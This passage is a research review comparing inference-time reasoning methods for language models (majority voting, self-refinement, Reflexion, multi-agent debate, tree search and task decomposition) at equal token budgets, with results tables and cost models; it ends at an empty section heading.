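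The real curve flattens as it rises, so this straight line runs slightly below it and gives the method a small advantage.

A debate among three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, used 2,539 tokens per GSM8K question and scored 74.0%, 3.9 points higher than a single sampled chain. But the same number of tokens is enough for eight to twelve chains, and voting with that budget scores 79.2%, 5.2 points higher than the debate.

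Comparing two methods on the same questions removes much of the noise, because a hard question lowers both scores. To estimate a 95% interval for the average difference, Mirzaei redrew the 150 questions at random 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and looked at how much the difference varied. The debate's interval ran from −10.0 to −0.7 points, which excludes zero, but Mirzaei tested seven methods on this model and benchmark. With seven independent tests, there is a 30% chance that at least one looks significant by luck (1 − 0.95⁷). The Holm correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by seven, the next by six and so on. The debate's corrected p-value was 0.11, so the method doesn't count as reliably worse.

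With 150 questions, the design can typically detect differences of five or six points, so a result of "no significant difference" does not rule out a modest benefit or loss.

### Critique, reflection and debate

Self-Refine is one of three methods from 2023 that appear in most of these comparisons. One model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it, with all the earlier drafts and comments in its context. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) allowed up to four rounds. In one example, the model wrote a loop to add the numbers from 1 to N, commented that the loop was slow and suggested the formula N(N + 1)/2, which it then used in the rewrite. The gains were largest on open-ended tasks. The preference score for GPT-4's replies in a conversation rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while its accuracy on mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback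 on mathematics was that everything looked good, so the model had little to act on when rewriting.

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, a model writes a note about what went wrong, and the next attempt starts over with up to three such notes in its context. A ReAct agent with this addition completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld games over repeated trials. In those games, a simple rule triggered reflection, for instance when the agent had taken more than 30 actions. On HotpotQA, however, the evaluator compared each answer with the reference answer, so the agent retried only when it was wrong.

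In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer separately, then each reads the others' answers and revises its own. After a fixed number of rounds, the control code usually takes a majority vote. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) reports that this beat single-model baselines, such as one chain of thought or one round of reflection, on six tasks.

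### Self-correction without feedback

Telling a model which answers are wrong gives it information that it won't have in normal use. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much of the reported gain depends on that information. In one condition, the researchers used the answer key to have the model review and revise only its wrong answers. In the other, the model reviewed every answer and decided for itself whether to change it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

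| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revising only wrong answers | Reviewing all, round 1 | Reviewing all, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

In every row, self-correction lowered accuracy without the answer key and raised it with the key. Guessing could account for most of GPT-3.5's 14-point gain on CommonsenseQA. The questions have five options, so a model that is told its answer is wrong and then picks two of the other four at random will find the right one half the time. This would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached.

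Without the key, the model risks spoiling answers that were already right. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, f the share of wrong answers that a review fixes and b the share of right answers that it breaks. Accuracy after the review is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

so the review helps only if (1 − a)f > ab. On GSM8K, GPT-4 got 191 of 200 questions right at first. It had nine errors to fix and 191 chances to introduce a new one, so f had to be more than 21 times b. By the second round it had a net loss of 13 answers. The better the model, the more selective its corrections have to be.

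GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonsenseQA was probably due in part to the prompt, which told the model to find problems with its answer and so implied that there were some. With a neutral prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell only from 84.0% to 83.0% after two rounds. Its accuracy fell with all three prompts that Huang and colleagues tried, but some of these drops amount to one question in 200, so the evidence that review failed to help GPT-4 Turbo is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Llama 2 70B did much worse under every prompt.

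Some of Self-Refine's gains also came from a weak first prompt. In one task, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly state that all of them were required. In the feedback step, the model then had to identify the missing ones. In a rerun with GPT-3.5, Self-Refine raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues made the requirement clear in the first prompt, a single output covered 81.8%, and Self-Refine lowered this to 75.1%.

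They also reran debate on the whole GSM8K test set, and whether it beat voting depended on how many answers the vote used. Three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% after two rounds of debate, slightly above the 82.5% for a vote over three answers. But the debate generates nine answers in all, and a vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

These results don't apply to corrections based on outside evidence, such as an error message from code or a search result. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* likewise separates unaided self-correction from methods that use tools, retrieved facts or extra training.

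### A shared cap of 20 queries or 10,000 tokens

In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison at equal token budgets to more methods. They gave each method up to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question, counting both input and output tokens. The questions came from GSM8K, two harder mathematics benchmarks (MATH and TheoremQA), CommonsenseQA and HotpotQA, with 100 from each. Most runs used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and others used Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B.

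Self-consistency usually matched or beat debate, Reflexion and several prompts that make the model plan, divide the question or reuse earlier answers as hints. It improved steadily as the token budget grew, while debate leveled off and Reflexion sometimes got worse. The main exception was HotpotQA, where self-consistency only tied with debate and Reflexion and lost to a prompt that asked for a plan first. That prompt was also combined with a majority vote, so the result supports changing the prompt used to generate each sample, not replacing the vote.

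The study reports no confidence intervals. Mirzaei estimates from the variation in his own data that a comparison on 100 questions is uncertain by three to eight points either way, and by more if it isn't paired. Individual wins in the study are therefore weak evidence, though the same pattern recurred across models and datasets.

Counting queries instead of tokens can reverse the result of a comparison. Wang and colleagues tested a prompt that asks for several solutions in a single query, so 15 queries could produce up to 60 solutions. The prompt appeared to beat self-consistency when they compared the methods by number of queries, but it never did when they compared them by number of tokens.

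### Why debate leveled off

Wang and colleagues ran debates with six agents and three rounds, or 18 queries per debate. The agents answer separately in the first round, so that round is identical to self-consistency with six chains. In later rounds they read one another's answers, and from that point debate gained less from each extra query.

The researchers attribute this to falling diversity, which they measured with entropy. If p(a) is the share of agents giving answer a, the entropy of a round is

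H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

The entropy H of the six agents' answers, using natural logarithms, is 0.69 when they split evenly between two answers and zero when they all agree. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, H fell from round to round in debate but not in independent sampling. An agent that reads a wrong answer may adopt it, and its vote then adds no new evidence.

Falling entropy alone doesn't show that this happened, because entropy also falls when agents persuade one another of the right answer. The harmful version is more plausible because accuracy leveled off. Mirzaei also cites a 2025 theoretical result by Choi and colleagues that supports it. In their model of debate, reading the other answers doesn't change an agent's expected belief in the correct answer, so any expected gain has to come from the vote.

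### Tree search on the Game of 24

Tree of Thoughts was the clearest case of a method beating self-consistency, but only with the stronger model. Wang and colleagues compared it with 100 sampled chains on the same 100 Game of 24 puzzles as the original paper. "Top answer" is the share of puzzles where the method's first choice was right, and "any answer" is the share where at least one of its answers was right.

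| Model | Method | Top answer | Any answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Tree of Thoughts, breadth 5 | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 100 chains of thought | 17% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 | Tree of Thoughts, breadth 5 | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 chains of thought | 4% | 46% |

With GPT-4, tree search did better on both measures. Sampling more chains wouldn't have closed the gap, because their success rate leveled off early. However, tree search needed a large token budget before it produced anything useful.

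Wang and colleagues say that tree search fell well behind self-consistency with GPT-3.5. Their detailed results support this only in the last column, where 100 chains lead by 11 points; tree search leads by 21 points when each method must commit to one answer. The last column is the relevant one for this puzzle because a program can check the answers, so GPT-3.5 did better with sampling and checking than with tree search. A plain majority vote over its answers, however, would have failed almost every time.

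The cost also depends on which model evaluates the steps. When GPT-4 both generated and evaluated them, 100 puzzles cost $159.87. Using GPT-3.5 as the evaluator cut this to $33.53, and the share of puzzles solved fell only from 76% to 72%.

### Thirty-six comparisons on small models

Mirzaei's July 2026 study repeated the equal-token test with proper statistics. It used three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It tested seven methods: a single greedy chain, a prompt to plan first, Self-Refine, Reflexion, a version of Reflexion that always retries, debate, and best-of-eight, in which the model writes eight solutions and then picks one. No method had access to the correct answers. Only four of the seven ran on the largest model, which makes 36 comparisons in all.

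None of the methods was reliably better than self-consistency at equal token use. The method tested was reliably worse in ten comparisons, and the other 26 were inconclusive. The table shows the difference from self-consistency in percentage points for the four methods that used the most tokens, with an asterisk where it remained significant after correction within that model and benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Self-Refine | Reflexion, always retrying | Best-of-eight | Debate |
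|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −6.3 | −5.0 | −7.7* | −5.2 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −9.0* | −8.1* | −5.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | −4.7* | −5.3* | −4.9 | −2.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | −5.1 | −4.2 | −14.1* | −2.4 |
| 7B, GSM8K | −3.6* | −5.5* | −2.6 | – |
| 7B, MATH-500 | −6.3* | −10.1* | −2.4 | – |

After correction for all 36 comparisons, only the two largest losses (−14.1 and −10.1) are still significant. But every number in the table is negative, which would be very unlikely if these methods were as good as voting.

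In five of the six settings, Self-Refine scored exactly the same as one greedy chain of thought while using five to six times as many tokens. In those five, the rounds of criticism either left the answers unchanged or introduced as many errors as they corrected.

The finding that no method beat voting is less certain than the finding that some did worse. A limit of 1,024 tokens per output cut off some long solutions to the competition problems, and these counted as wrong. This hurts methods that give a single final answer more than voting, which can still produce the right answer when a few chains are unfinished. Mirzaei repeated the analysis using only questions where every method had produced a readable answer. On the 7B model, best-of-eight went from 2.4 points behind voting to 2.7 points ahead, and on the 3B model the planning prompt's lead grew from 4.9 to 8.5 points. Both leads were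 now statistically significant. However, the smaller set leaves out the longest and hardest problems, so neither analysis is clearly right.

### Counting eight answers or judging them

Best-of-eight allows a cleaner test because majority voting can be applied to the same eight solutions. The model and the samples are then identical, and only the method of choosing the final answer differs.

| Model and benchmark | Model picks one | Majority vote | Difference |
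|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 |

The vote was significantly better on both smaller models. When choosing among its eight solutions, the 1.5B model picked the first one listed about three-quarters of the time, and its accuracy was only one to three points above that of a single random chain.

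On the 7B model, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The main change from the 1.5B model was that it agreed with the vote more often, departing from it on 8 of 150 GSM8K questions instead of 30, but it was not clearly a better judge. When the model and the vote disagreed and one of them was right, it was still usually the vote. The scores imply only five such cases on GSM8K and six on MATH-500 at 7B, too few to show whether a larger model's judgment would be more accurate than the vote.

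Training may change this. Mirzaei cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which a 7B model trained to check solutions beat majority voting. Wang and colleagues instead used a model's judgment to weight votes. They asked it several times whether each answer was correct and weighted that answer's vote by the share of yes responses. This beat ordinary voting on GSM8K and MATH but did worse on the other three benchmarks.

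Methods that rewrite an answer did not recover in the same way. At 7B, Self-Refine and the version of Reflexion that always retries were still 3.6 to 10.1 points below the curve. Rewriting can introduce a new error into a correct solution, whereas a model that picks among eight solutions can at worst pick a bad one. Rewriting also leaves one final answer instead of eight to vote on.

### When Reflexion never retried

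On the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, standard Reflexion looked better than the version that always retries. It scored 74.0% on GSM8K, 3.9 points above the curve, with only 323 tokens per question. It used so few tokens because standard Reflexion retries only when the evaluator marks an answer wrong, and the model marked its own first answer correct on all 300 questions. It never wrote a reflection, so the score is that of a single chain of thought.

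The 3B model stopped after its first answer on 77% of GSM8K questions but only 31% of MATH-500 questions. The same code therefore works as a different method depending on the model and the task. Wording the evaluator's question differently might also have produced more retries.

Larger models can fail this way too. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether its own answers were right. On GSM8K, it accepted 99.2% of its correct answers but rejected only 15.6% of its wrong ones. It rejected 46.1% of its wrong answers on MATH and 2.9% on HotpotQA. With a perfect evaluator, Reflexion beat self-consistency by a wide margin, so its notes can help when they follow a real failure. Developers who use a method with an optional step should log how often that step runs, because they can't tell from the accuracy figure if it never ran.

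### Agents that spend their budget reading one another

Debate has a further cost when a model's reading and writing share one limited context window. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, published a theory of this trade-off. Suppose each of n agents has a window of W tokens, the question takes q, fixed instructions take c, and each message from another agent takes m. The room left for reasoning is

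g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m

They measured how a single agent's accuracy depends on g by cutting off its output at different lengths. The results fit the curve

accuracy = p_max · g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ)

Here p_max is the accuracy with unlimited room, g₀ is roughly the length of a typical solution, and κ sets how sharply accuracy rises around that length. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, p_max is 87.4%, g₀ is 256 tokens and κ is 6.9. With a window of 1,200 tokens and average values of 128 for q, 64 for c and 320 for m, the formulas give the following.

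| Agents | Tokens left for reasoning | Predicted accuracy of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,008 | 87.4% |
| 2 | 688 | 87.3% |
| 3 | 368 | 80.8% |
| 4 | 48 | Almost zero |

Adding a fourth agent leaves each agent too few tokens to finish a solution, and voting can't fix that. Self-consistency chains don't read one another, so each keeps 1,008 tokens no matter how many chains the developer samples.

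Debate can still win if reading other answers makes each agent more accurate. In this example with three agents, reading would have to raise p_max by about seven points to make up for the lost room to write. The researchers tested two models on two benchmarks, giving them plenty of room to write. Reading another agent's answer changed accuracy by between −3.8 and +4.1 points, and lowered it by 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K.

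They then ran both methods on four benchmarks with five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, matching the window and the number of agents. Self-consistency did at least as well as debate in 93% of 980 settings. It was significantly better in 57% and significantly worse in 0.5%. Self-refinement also did worse in small windows because the model has to reread its draft. In the smallest window, two rounds of revision lowered accuracy by 1 to 44 points from the first draft.

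How far debate falls behind self-consistency depends heavily on the size of the context window. At 1,200 tokens, self-consistency led by 42 points on average, or by 14 when settings that left agents almost no room to write were excluded. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the lead fell below one point at 6,000 tokens and was indistinguishable from zero up to 32,000. The theory therefore explains why debate fails in small windows, but it is little reason to reject debate in large ones, where the two methods are equally accurate and debate only processes more text. Reasoning models write much longer chains, so with them debate would fail in larger windows too. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Wunderlich and colleagues that found the opposite ranking when each agent has a separate context.

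### Other measures of cost

Mirzaei counted only generated tokens, which favors methods that reread a lot of text. In best-of-eight, the model reads all eight solutions before choosing, so it reads 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for each one it writes. Self-consistency reads only 0.22 to 0.37. Counting both kinds of token increased best-of-eight's largest loss from 14.1 to 16.8 points. Mirzaei couldn't redo the count for Self-Refine, Reflexion or debate because he hadn't stored all their intermediate text, but those methods also reread more than self-consistency does.

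The price depends on the provider. Wang and colleagues write it as

price = α₁ · (tokens read) + α₂ · (tokens written)

where α₁ is often lower than α₂. If a service can produce several samples from one prompt, it may charge for reading that prompt only once, which makes voting cheaper still. Voting is also faster when enough hardware is available, because the chains can run at the same time. Self-Refine and Reflexion have to finish each round before starting the next.

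### Where voting isn't available

Mirzaei's results cover only mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and only small models that don't reason at length by default. They don't show how well critique or debate would work with a leading model in late 2026. Wang and colleagues tested more kinds of question and larger models, but those models are from 2023 and early 2024.

Mathematics also suits voting because the answers can match. Summaries and emails rarely do, so self-consistency isn't an option for those tasks. Self-Refine made its largest gains on this kind of task. Feedback that an email is too blunt can improve it even if the first draft had no errors, whereas changing a correct number can only make the answer worse.

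Madaan and colleagues compared several rounds of revision with a single draft, so the costs were still unequal. A fairer test would put every requirement into the initial prompt, as Huang and colleagues did, and use as many tokens on several independent drafts as on revision. The model would choose one of those drafts, and people would compare it with the revised draft without knowing which was which.

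## Splitting a task into parts or among several agents

Decomposition gives each model call a smaller piece of the problem, whereas majority voting, critique and debate have every call work on the whole. A smaller piece is easier to get right and to check, but the pieces have to be chosen, and each call has to pass on what the next one needs. On short questions, a single model has mostly done as well as a divided system with the same amount of compute. The clearest gains from splitting come on long tasks with clearly separable parts.

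### One question divided four ways

*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about tidying a garage that holds 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers. The electrical items go in a weatherproof cabinet, and the model must work out how many there are. It must first decide which items are electrical and then add 1 + 3 + 1 to get 5.

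- Self-ask: exemplars teach the model to write a follow-up question, answer it, and repeat until it can answer the original. Here it asks which items are electrical, then how many of them there are.
- Least-to-most: the model lists simpler sub-questions first. The control code then asks them in order and adds each answer to the prompt for the next.
- Plan-then-execute: a planner writes a plan z from the question x, and an executor draws the answer from p(y | x, z).
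- Separate agents: one agent sorts the items and sends a message to another, which does the sum.

The table shows what each method passes on and how this question could go wrong.

| Method | What the next step receives | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-ask | Everything written so far | The model overlooks the extension cords, and the error stays in the text |
| Least-to-most | The question and the earlier answers | The list never asks which items are electrical |
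| Plan-then-execute | The question and the plan | The plan says to count tools with a motor, so the executor answers 2 |
| Separate agents | Perhaps only a message | The message names the drill, cords and blower without their numbers, so the answer is 3 |

The message in the last row is correct but omits the numbers, because the first agent was asked only which items are electrical. Sending the whole question with the message would prevent this error, but on a long task it would also bring back the long context that splitting was meant to avoid.

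### The arithmetic of a hundred steps

Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the control code instead takes a majority vote over three independent attempts at each step, a step succeeds with probability

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997

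and the whole task succeeds about 97% of the time (0.9997¹⁰⁰).

This takes 300 attempted steps. Three complete runs would use the same number of steps but succeed much less often. A majority vote over their final answers would be right only 30% of the time if all wrong runs gave the same answer, and even a perfect check of the final answers would find a correct one only 75% of the time. Voting at each step works better because it catches an error before later steps build on it.

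The 97% depends on independence, which is doubtful when all three attempts come from the same model and prompt. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, give a simple way to represent shared errors. With probability ρ, all attempts at a step have the same outcome, and otherwise they are independent. If a single attempt fails with probability ε, a vote over three fails with probability

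ρε + (1 − ρ)(3ε² − 2ε³)

For ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, this gives the following success rates.

| Chance of a shared outcome, ρ | Three attempts per step | Unlimited attempts per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 61% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% |

Running more attempts can't remove errors that all the attempts share. These errors can come from an ambiguous instruction, a fact the model doesn't know or a mistake in a message included in every attempt.

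### A million moves without an error

In 2025 Meyerson and colleagues used voting at every step to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of about a million moves without errors, as Anchan and Sen recount. A puzzle with 20 disks takes about that many moves (at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575). In Apple's experiments, the accuracy of reasoning models that wrote out all the moves had collapsed at around eight or nine disks.

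Each call in the million-step run chose a single move. The control code kept sampling until one answer was k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p, votes are independent and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each vote has a 0.99 chance of being correct and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the wrong answer wins about once in a million steps, so a million-step run would succeed only about a third of the time. Requiring a lead of four votes raises the success rate to 99%.

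Handovers on this puzzle lose almost no information, because a short message can describe the position of every disk. This matters as much as the voting. If each handover had even a one in 100,000 chance of spoiling the run, the whole run would succeed only about 0.003% of the time. The puzzle also divides naturally into identical small steps, which few practical tasks do. A short Python program solves it with far less computation, so the experiment is best read as a demonstration that voting can control compounding errors.

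### Follow-up questions that barely help

AgentCoMa measures how much difficulty comes from combining steps. Each of its 180 test questions needs one commonsense choice and one arithmetic operation, and Alazraki and colleagues also wrote each step as a separate question. On average, 16 open models prompted with chain of thought got both separate questions right 80% of the time but the combined question only 51% of the time, a compositionality gap of 29 points. Paid crowd-workers showed no such gap, getting both parts right 79% of the time and the combined question right 83% of the time.

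Self-ask was designed to narrow this gap and had done so on other benchmarks, but on AgentCoMa a gap of 27 points remained. Ten of the 16 models scored higher with self-ask than with chain of thought, four scored lower and two scored the same. Llama 3.1 8B gained 11 points, while a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model lost 14.

The separate questions gave the models more help than self-ask does. In the garage example, the separate arithmetic question already names the drill, the cords and the blower, so a person has divided the problem and supplied the right answer to the first part. With self-ask, the model has to do both itself. The 80% is therefore a rough guide to what a very good split might achieve with these models, and self-ask fell 27 points short of it.

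The gap also depends on which skills a task combines. With chain of thought, it was below one point on MultiArith, where both steps are arithmetic, and negligible on Bamboogle, where both require factual knowledge. Most failures on Bamboogle occurred because the model couldn't answer one of the parts, and dividing the question wouldn't fix that.

### Several agents with one agent's thinking budget

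Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do better. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context available to a single agent, and M the messages that agents produce from C. The messages can leave out information from C but can't add any, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An ideal reader of the full context can therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. It also doesn't cover agents that bring in new information, for example by running their own searches.

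Tran and Kiela tested models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families on questions that require several facts. They gave one agent a budget of thinking tokens, then divided the same budget among several agents in five arrangements: a planner with workers in sequence, workers on parallel sub-tasks, specialist roles, a debate, and independent workers with a judge. At every budget above the smallest, the single agent scored highest or statistically tied for highest.

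The margins were often small. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, compared with 38.0% for debate, 37.6% for sequential workers, 36.5% for specialist roles and 34.2% for parallel sub-tasks. With 100 tokens, debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela give this result little weight because the budget was too small for useful reasoning under either approach.

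Token use was also not matched exactly, and the differences mostly favor the multi-agent systems. The budget excludes the text that agents read, and agents that exchange messages read more. Gemini also tends to stop thinking well before the requested limit, so several short calls can produce more reasoning than one long call with the same nominal budget. This may explain one exception, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.0% on the FRAMES questions with sequential workers and 60.0% alone.

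Tran and Kiela also tested cases where the assumption of perfect context use fails. When they masked or replaced much of the context, the multi-agent system did better than the single agent, according to Anchan and Sen. Long tasks could have a similar effect if a model loses track of material in its context.

### Workflows that help one task and hurt another

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) compared single-model and multi-agent workflows, mainly on Pangu-7B, an open model that can answer with or without thinking first. In the reflection workflow, one agent answers and another criticizes and revises the answer. In adversarial debate, two agents argue opposite sides before a judge. The table gives percentage accuracy on difficult arithmetic (GSM-Hard), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and short programming tasks (HumanEval).

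| Workflow | GSM-Hard | ARC-Challenge | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no thinking | 61.7 | 86.9 | 84.2 |
| Plan-then-execute, no thinking | 63.4 | 79.4 | 92.7 |
| Reflection, no thinking | 67.8 | 91.8 | 89.0 |
| Adversarial debate, no thinking | 48.4 | 82.5 | 78.7 |
| One model, thinking | 65.9 | 90.0 | 95.7 |

Planning helped with programming, where the work often has natural parts, but hurt on science questions, where a plan may only restrict an answer the model already knows. One model with thinking turned on beat every workflow on programming, but reflection without thinking did slightly better than it on the other two tasks.

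Adding agents to the thinking model helped little. Li and colleagues tested one workflow per task. Planning lowered the GSM-Hard score by 1.4 points, reflection lowered the HumanEval score by 4.3, and a cooperative debate raised the ARC-Challenge score by 1.5. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a 4.3-point drop is seven problems. They also didn't equalize token use across the comparisons, and some debates used about 70,000 tokens on a single science question.

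*Do Multi-Agents Solve Better Than Single?* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested a more natural division of labor on geometry problems with diagrams. An interpreter turns the diagram into a list of formal statements, such as which lines are parallel, and a solver reasons from the list and the question. Each cell shows the share of problems solved in at least one of three attempts, first by one model alone and then by the pair.

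| Solver | Geometry3K | MathVerse | OlympiadBench | We-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 53.2 → 60.1 | 52.2 → 46.2 | 52.4 → 61.8 | 43.1 → 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 68.7 → 72.1 | 66.7 → 67.8 | 57.9 → 64.6 | 54.4 → 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.2 → 83.9 | 75.1 → 74.7 | 73.8 → 71.3 | 61.2 → 62.9 |

The open Qwen models did better in a pair than alone in seven of eight comparisons, while Gemini did slightly better alone on three of the four benchmarks. But Gemini was the interpreter in all of these pairs, and having a much stronger model read the diagrams seems to account for much of the Qwen models' gain. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model read the Geometry3K diagrams for a separate solver, Qwen3-8B, the pair scored 42.3%. With Gemini as the interpreter, the same solver scored 79.5%.

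The results support pairing a weak solver with a strong interpreter. They are weaker evidence that splitting itself helps open models or hurts proprietary ones. Gemini was the only proprietary model tested both ways, and it solved about eight fewer of the 601 Geometry3K problems when the task was split.

### A long table that rewarded an expert's split

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, on a task they wrote to suit multi-agent systems. Each problem contains 30 days of share prices for several companies and the trades of several investors. The model has to find which investor was first or last to reach a given profit or loss. For an investor who bought at $50 and wants a 20% profit, for example, it has to calculate a target price of $60 and search the price data for days when the share reached it.

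The researchers designed a system specifically for this task:

1. One agent turns the question into a structured description.
2. For each investor, an extractor agent copies the relevant prices out of the long table.
3. A calculator agent works only from that extract.
4. A Python program runs the investors' chains in parallel and compares the results to pick the winner.

GPT-5 scored 57.0% with a majority vote over five chains of thought and 96.5% with this system. Anchan and Sen report similar costs for the two, $478 for voting and $555 for the system. The score of the open model GPT-OSS-120B rose from 26.1% to 36.1%, but GPT-4o's rose only from 22.1% to 22.6%, because it kept making retrieval and calculation errors even on the smaller pieces.

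The comparison changes more than the number of agents. The expert system also has code that coordinates the work and compares dates, and it was built with a person's knowledge of how to solve this type of problem. A single GPT-5 agent with a Python interpreter would have been a useful baseline, since a program can search a price table exactly. The result shows that dividing the work well between models and code can help a great deal, but not how much of the gain comes from having several agents.

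Jwalapuram and colleagues also tested six frameworks that design a multi-agent system automatically. On the price-table task, only three combinations of framework and model were significantly better than voting, gaining 4.3 to 6.6 points at about two to five times the cost. On established benchmarks, voting usually did better than the frameworks, sometimes at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems, where some frameworks improved the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

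Many of the generated systems hardly divided the work. In DyLAN, a framework that picks agents with different roles, GPT-5 agents agreed immediately in over 90% of cases. Giving every DyLAN agent the same generic role worked slightly better than giving them specialties (54.4% to 53.4%). Seven of the 14 final workflows from AFlow, which searches for good designs, just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which is nearly the same as self-consistency. Four of those seven scored below the voting baseline.

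### Attention costs and handover costs

Anchan and Sen published a model in October 2026 that could explain why splitting works on some tasks and fails on others. When an agent works alone, its context keeps growing, which may make each step less reliable. A fresh agent avoids this problem but works from a summary, and it does worse when the summary leaves out something it needs.

Let ε(c) be the chance that a step fails when the context is c tokens long. The model uses g(c) = −ln(1 − ε(c)), which is close to ε(c) when failures are rare and can be added up over steps. Suppose g rises by λ for each token of context, each step adds k tokens, a summary has s tokens, and each handover costs h in the same units as g. Handing over after every step beats a single agent when the number of steps L satisfies

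L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

For illustration, Anchan and Sen take an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time, with λ = 0.000005, k = 400, s = 300 and h = 0.02. The right-hand side is then 21.5, so splitting wins from 22 transactions on. Handing over after every transaction is wasteful, though. On long tasks the best number of steps per agent is about

√(2h / (λk))

which is 4.5 here. If context length has no effect on accuracy, λ is zero and splitting never wins.

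This fits the short questions that Tran and Kiela used, where little context builds up, and the long price tables, where each extractor and calculator handles one investor. It also fits GPT-4o's failure to improve, since a fresh context can't help a model that fails even with a short one. The matches are only qualitative, because Anchan and Sen didn't measure the curves for those models and tasks. A single agent that clears its context and continues from a summary should gain as much as a new agent would, so the model supports managing context rather than adding agents.

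Their own experiment used gpt-oss-20b on artificial ledgers in which some transactions refer back to earlier ones. The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with over 36,000. The multi-agent system gave each agent five transactions and a note from the previous agent. The researchers measured the effects of context and handovers in separate runs and used these measurements to predict how often each system would succeed.

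| Transactions | One agent, predicted → observed | Fresh agents, predicted → observed | Final balance right, one agent / fresh agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% → 50% | 61% → 69% | 49% / 64% |
| 50 | 1% → 6% | 27% → 24% | 4% / 18% |
| 100 | 0% → 0% | 7% → 11% | 0% / 10% |

The predictions cover runs in which every transaction is right and the balance is copied correctly into each note. They exclude percentage fees, which are automatically wrong if the balance is wrong. The model correctly predicted which system would do better at all three lengths, and its predictions were within nine points of every observed rate.

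The model's estimate of the crossover was 10 transactions, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27, but the experiment doesn't confirm it because the shortest ledger tested had 20. The estimated handover penalty was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers settled their final analysis after the runs ended. The fresh agents had extra tokens for writing notes, so they generated more text than the single agent on the shorter ledgers. At 100 transactions, the two systems generated about the same amount, but the single agent read ten times as much.

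Extra context affects some kinds of step more than others. In a pilot, Anchan and Sen padded arithmetic problems with up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The share of wrong numbers barely changed, from 5.5% to 6.0%, but the share of responses without the required answer line rose from 0% to 25.5%. The format instruction was at the top of the prompt, far from the question. Repeating it next to the question might fix this without a second agent, but the pilot didn't test this.

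### Failures between agents

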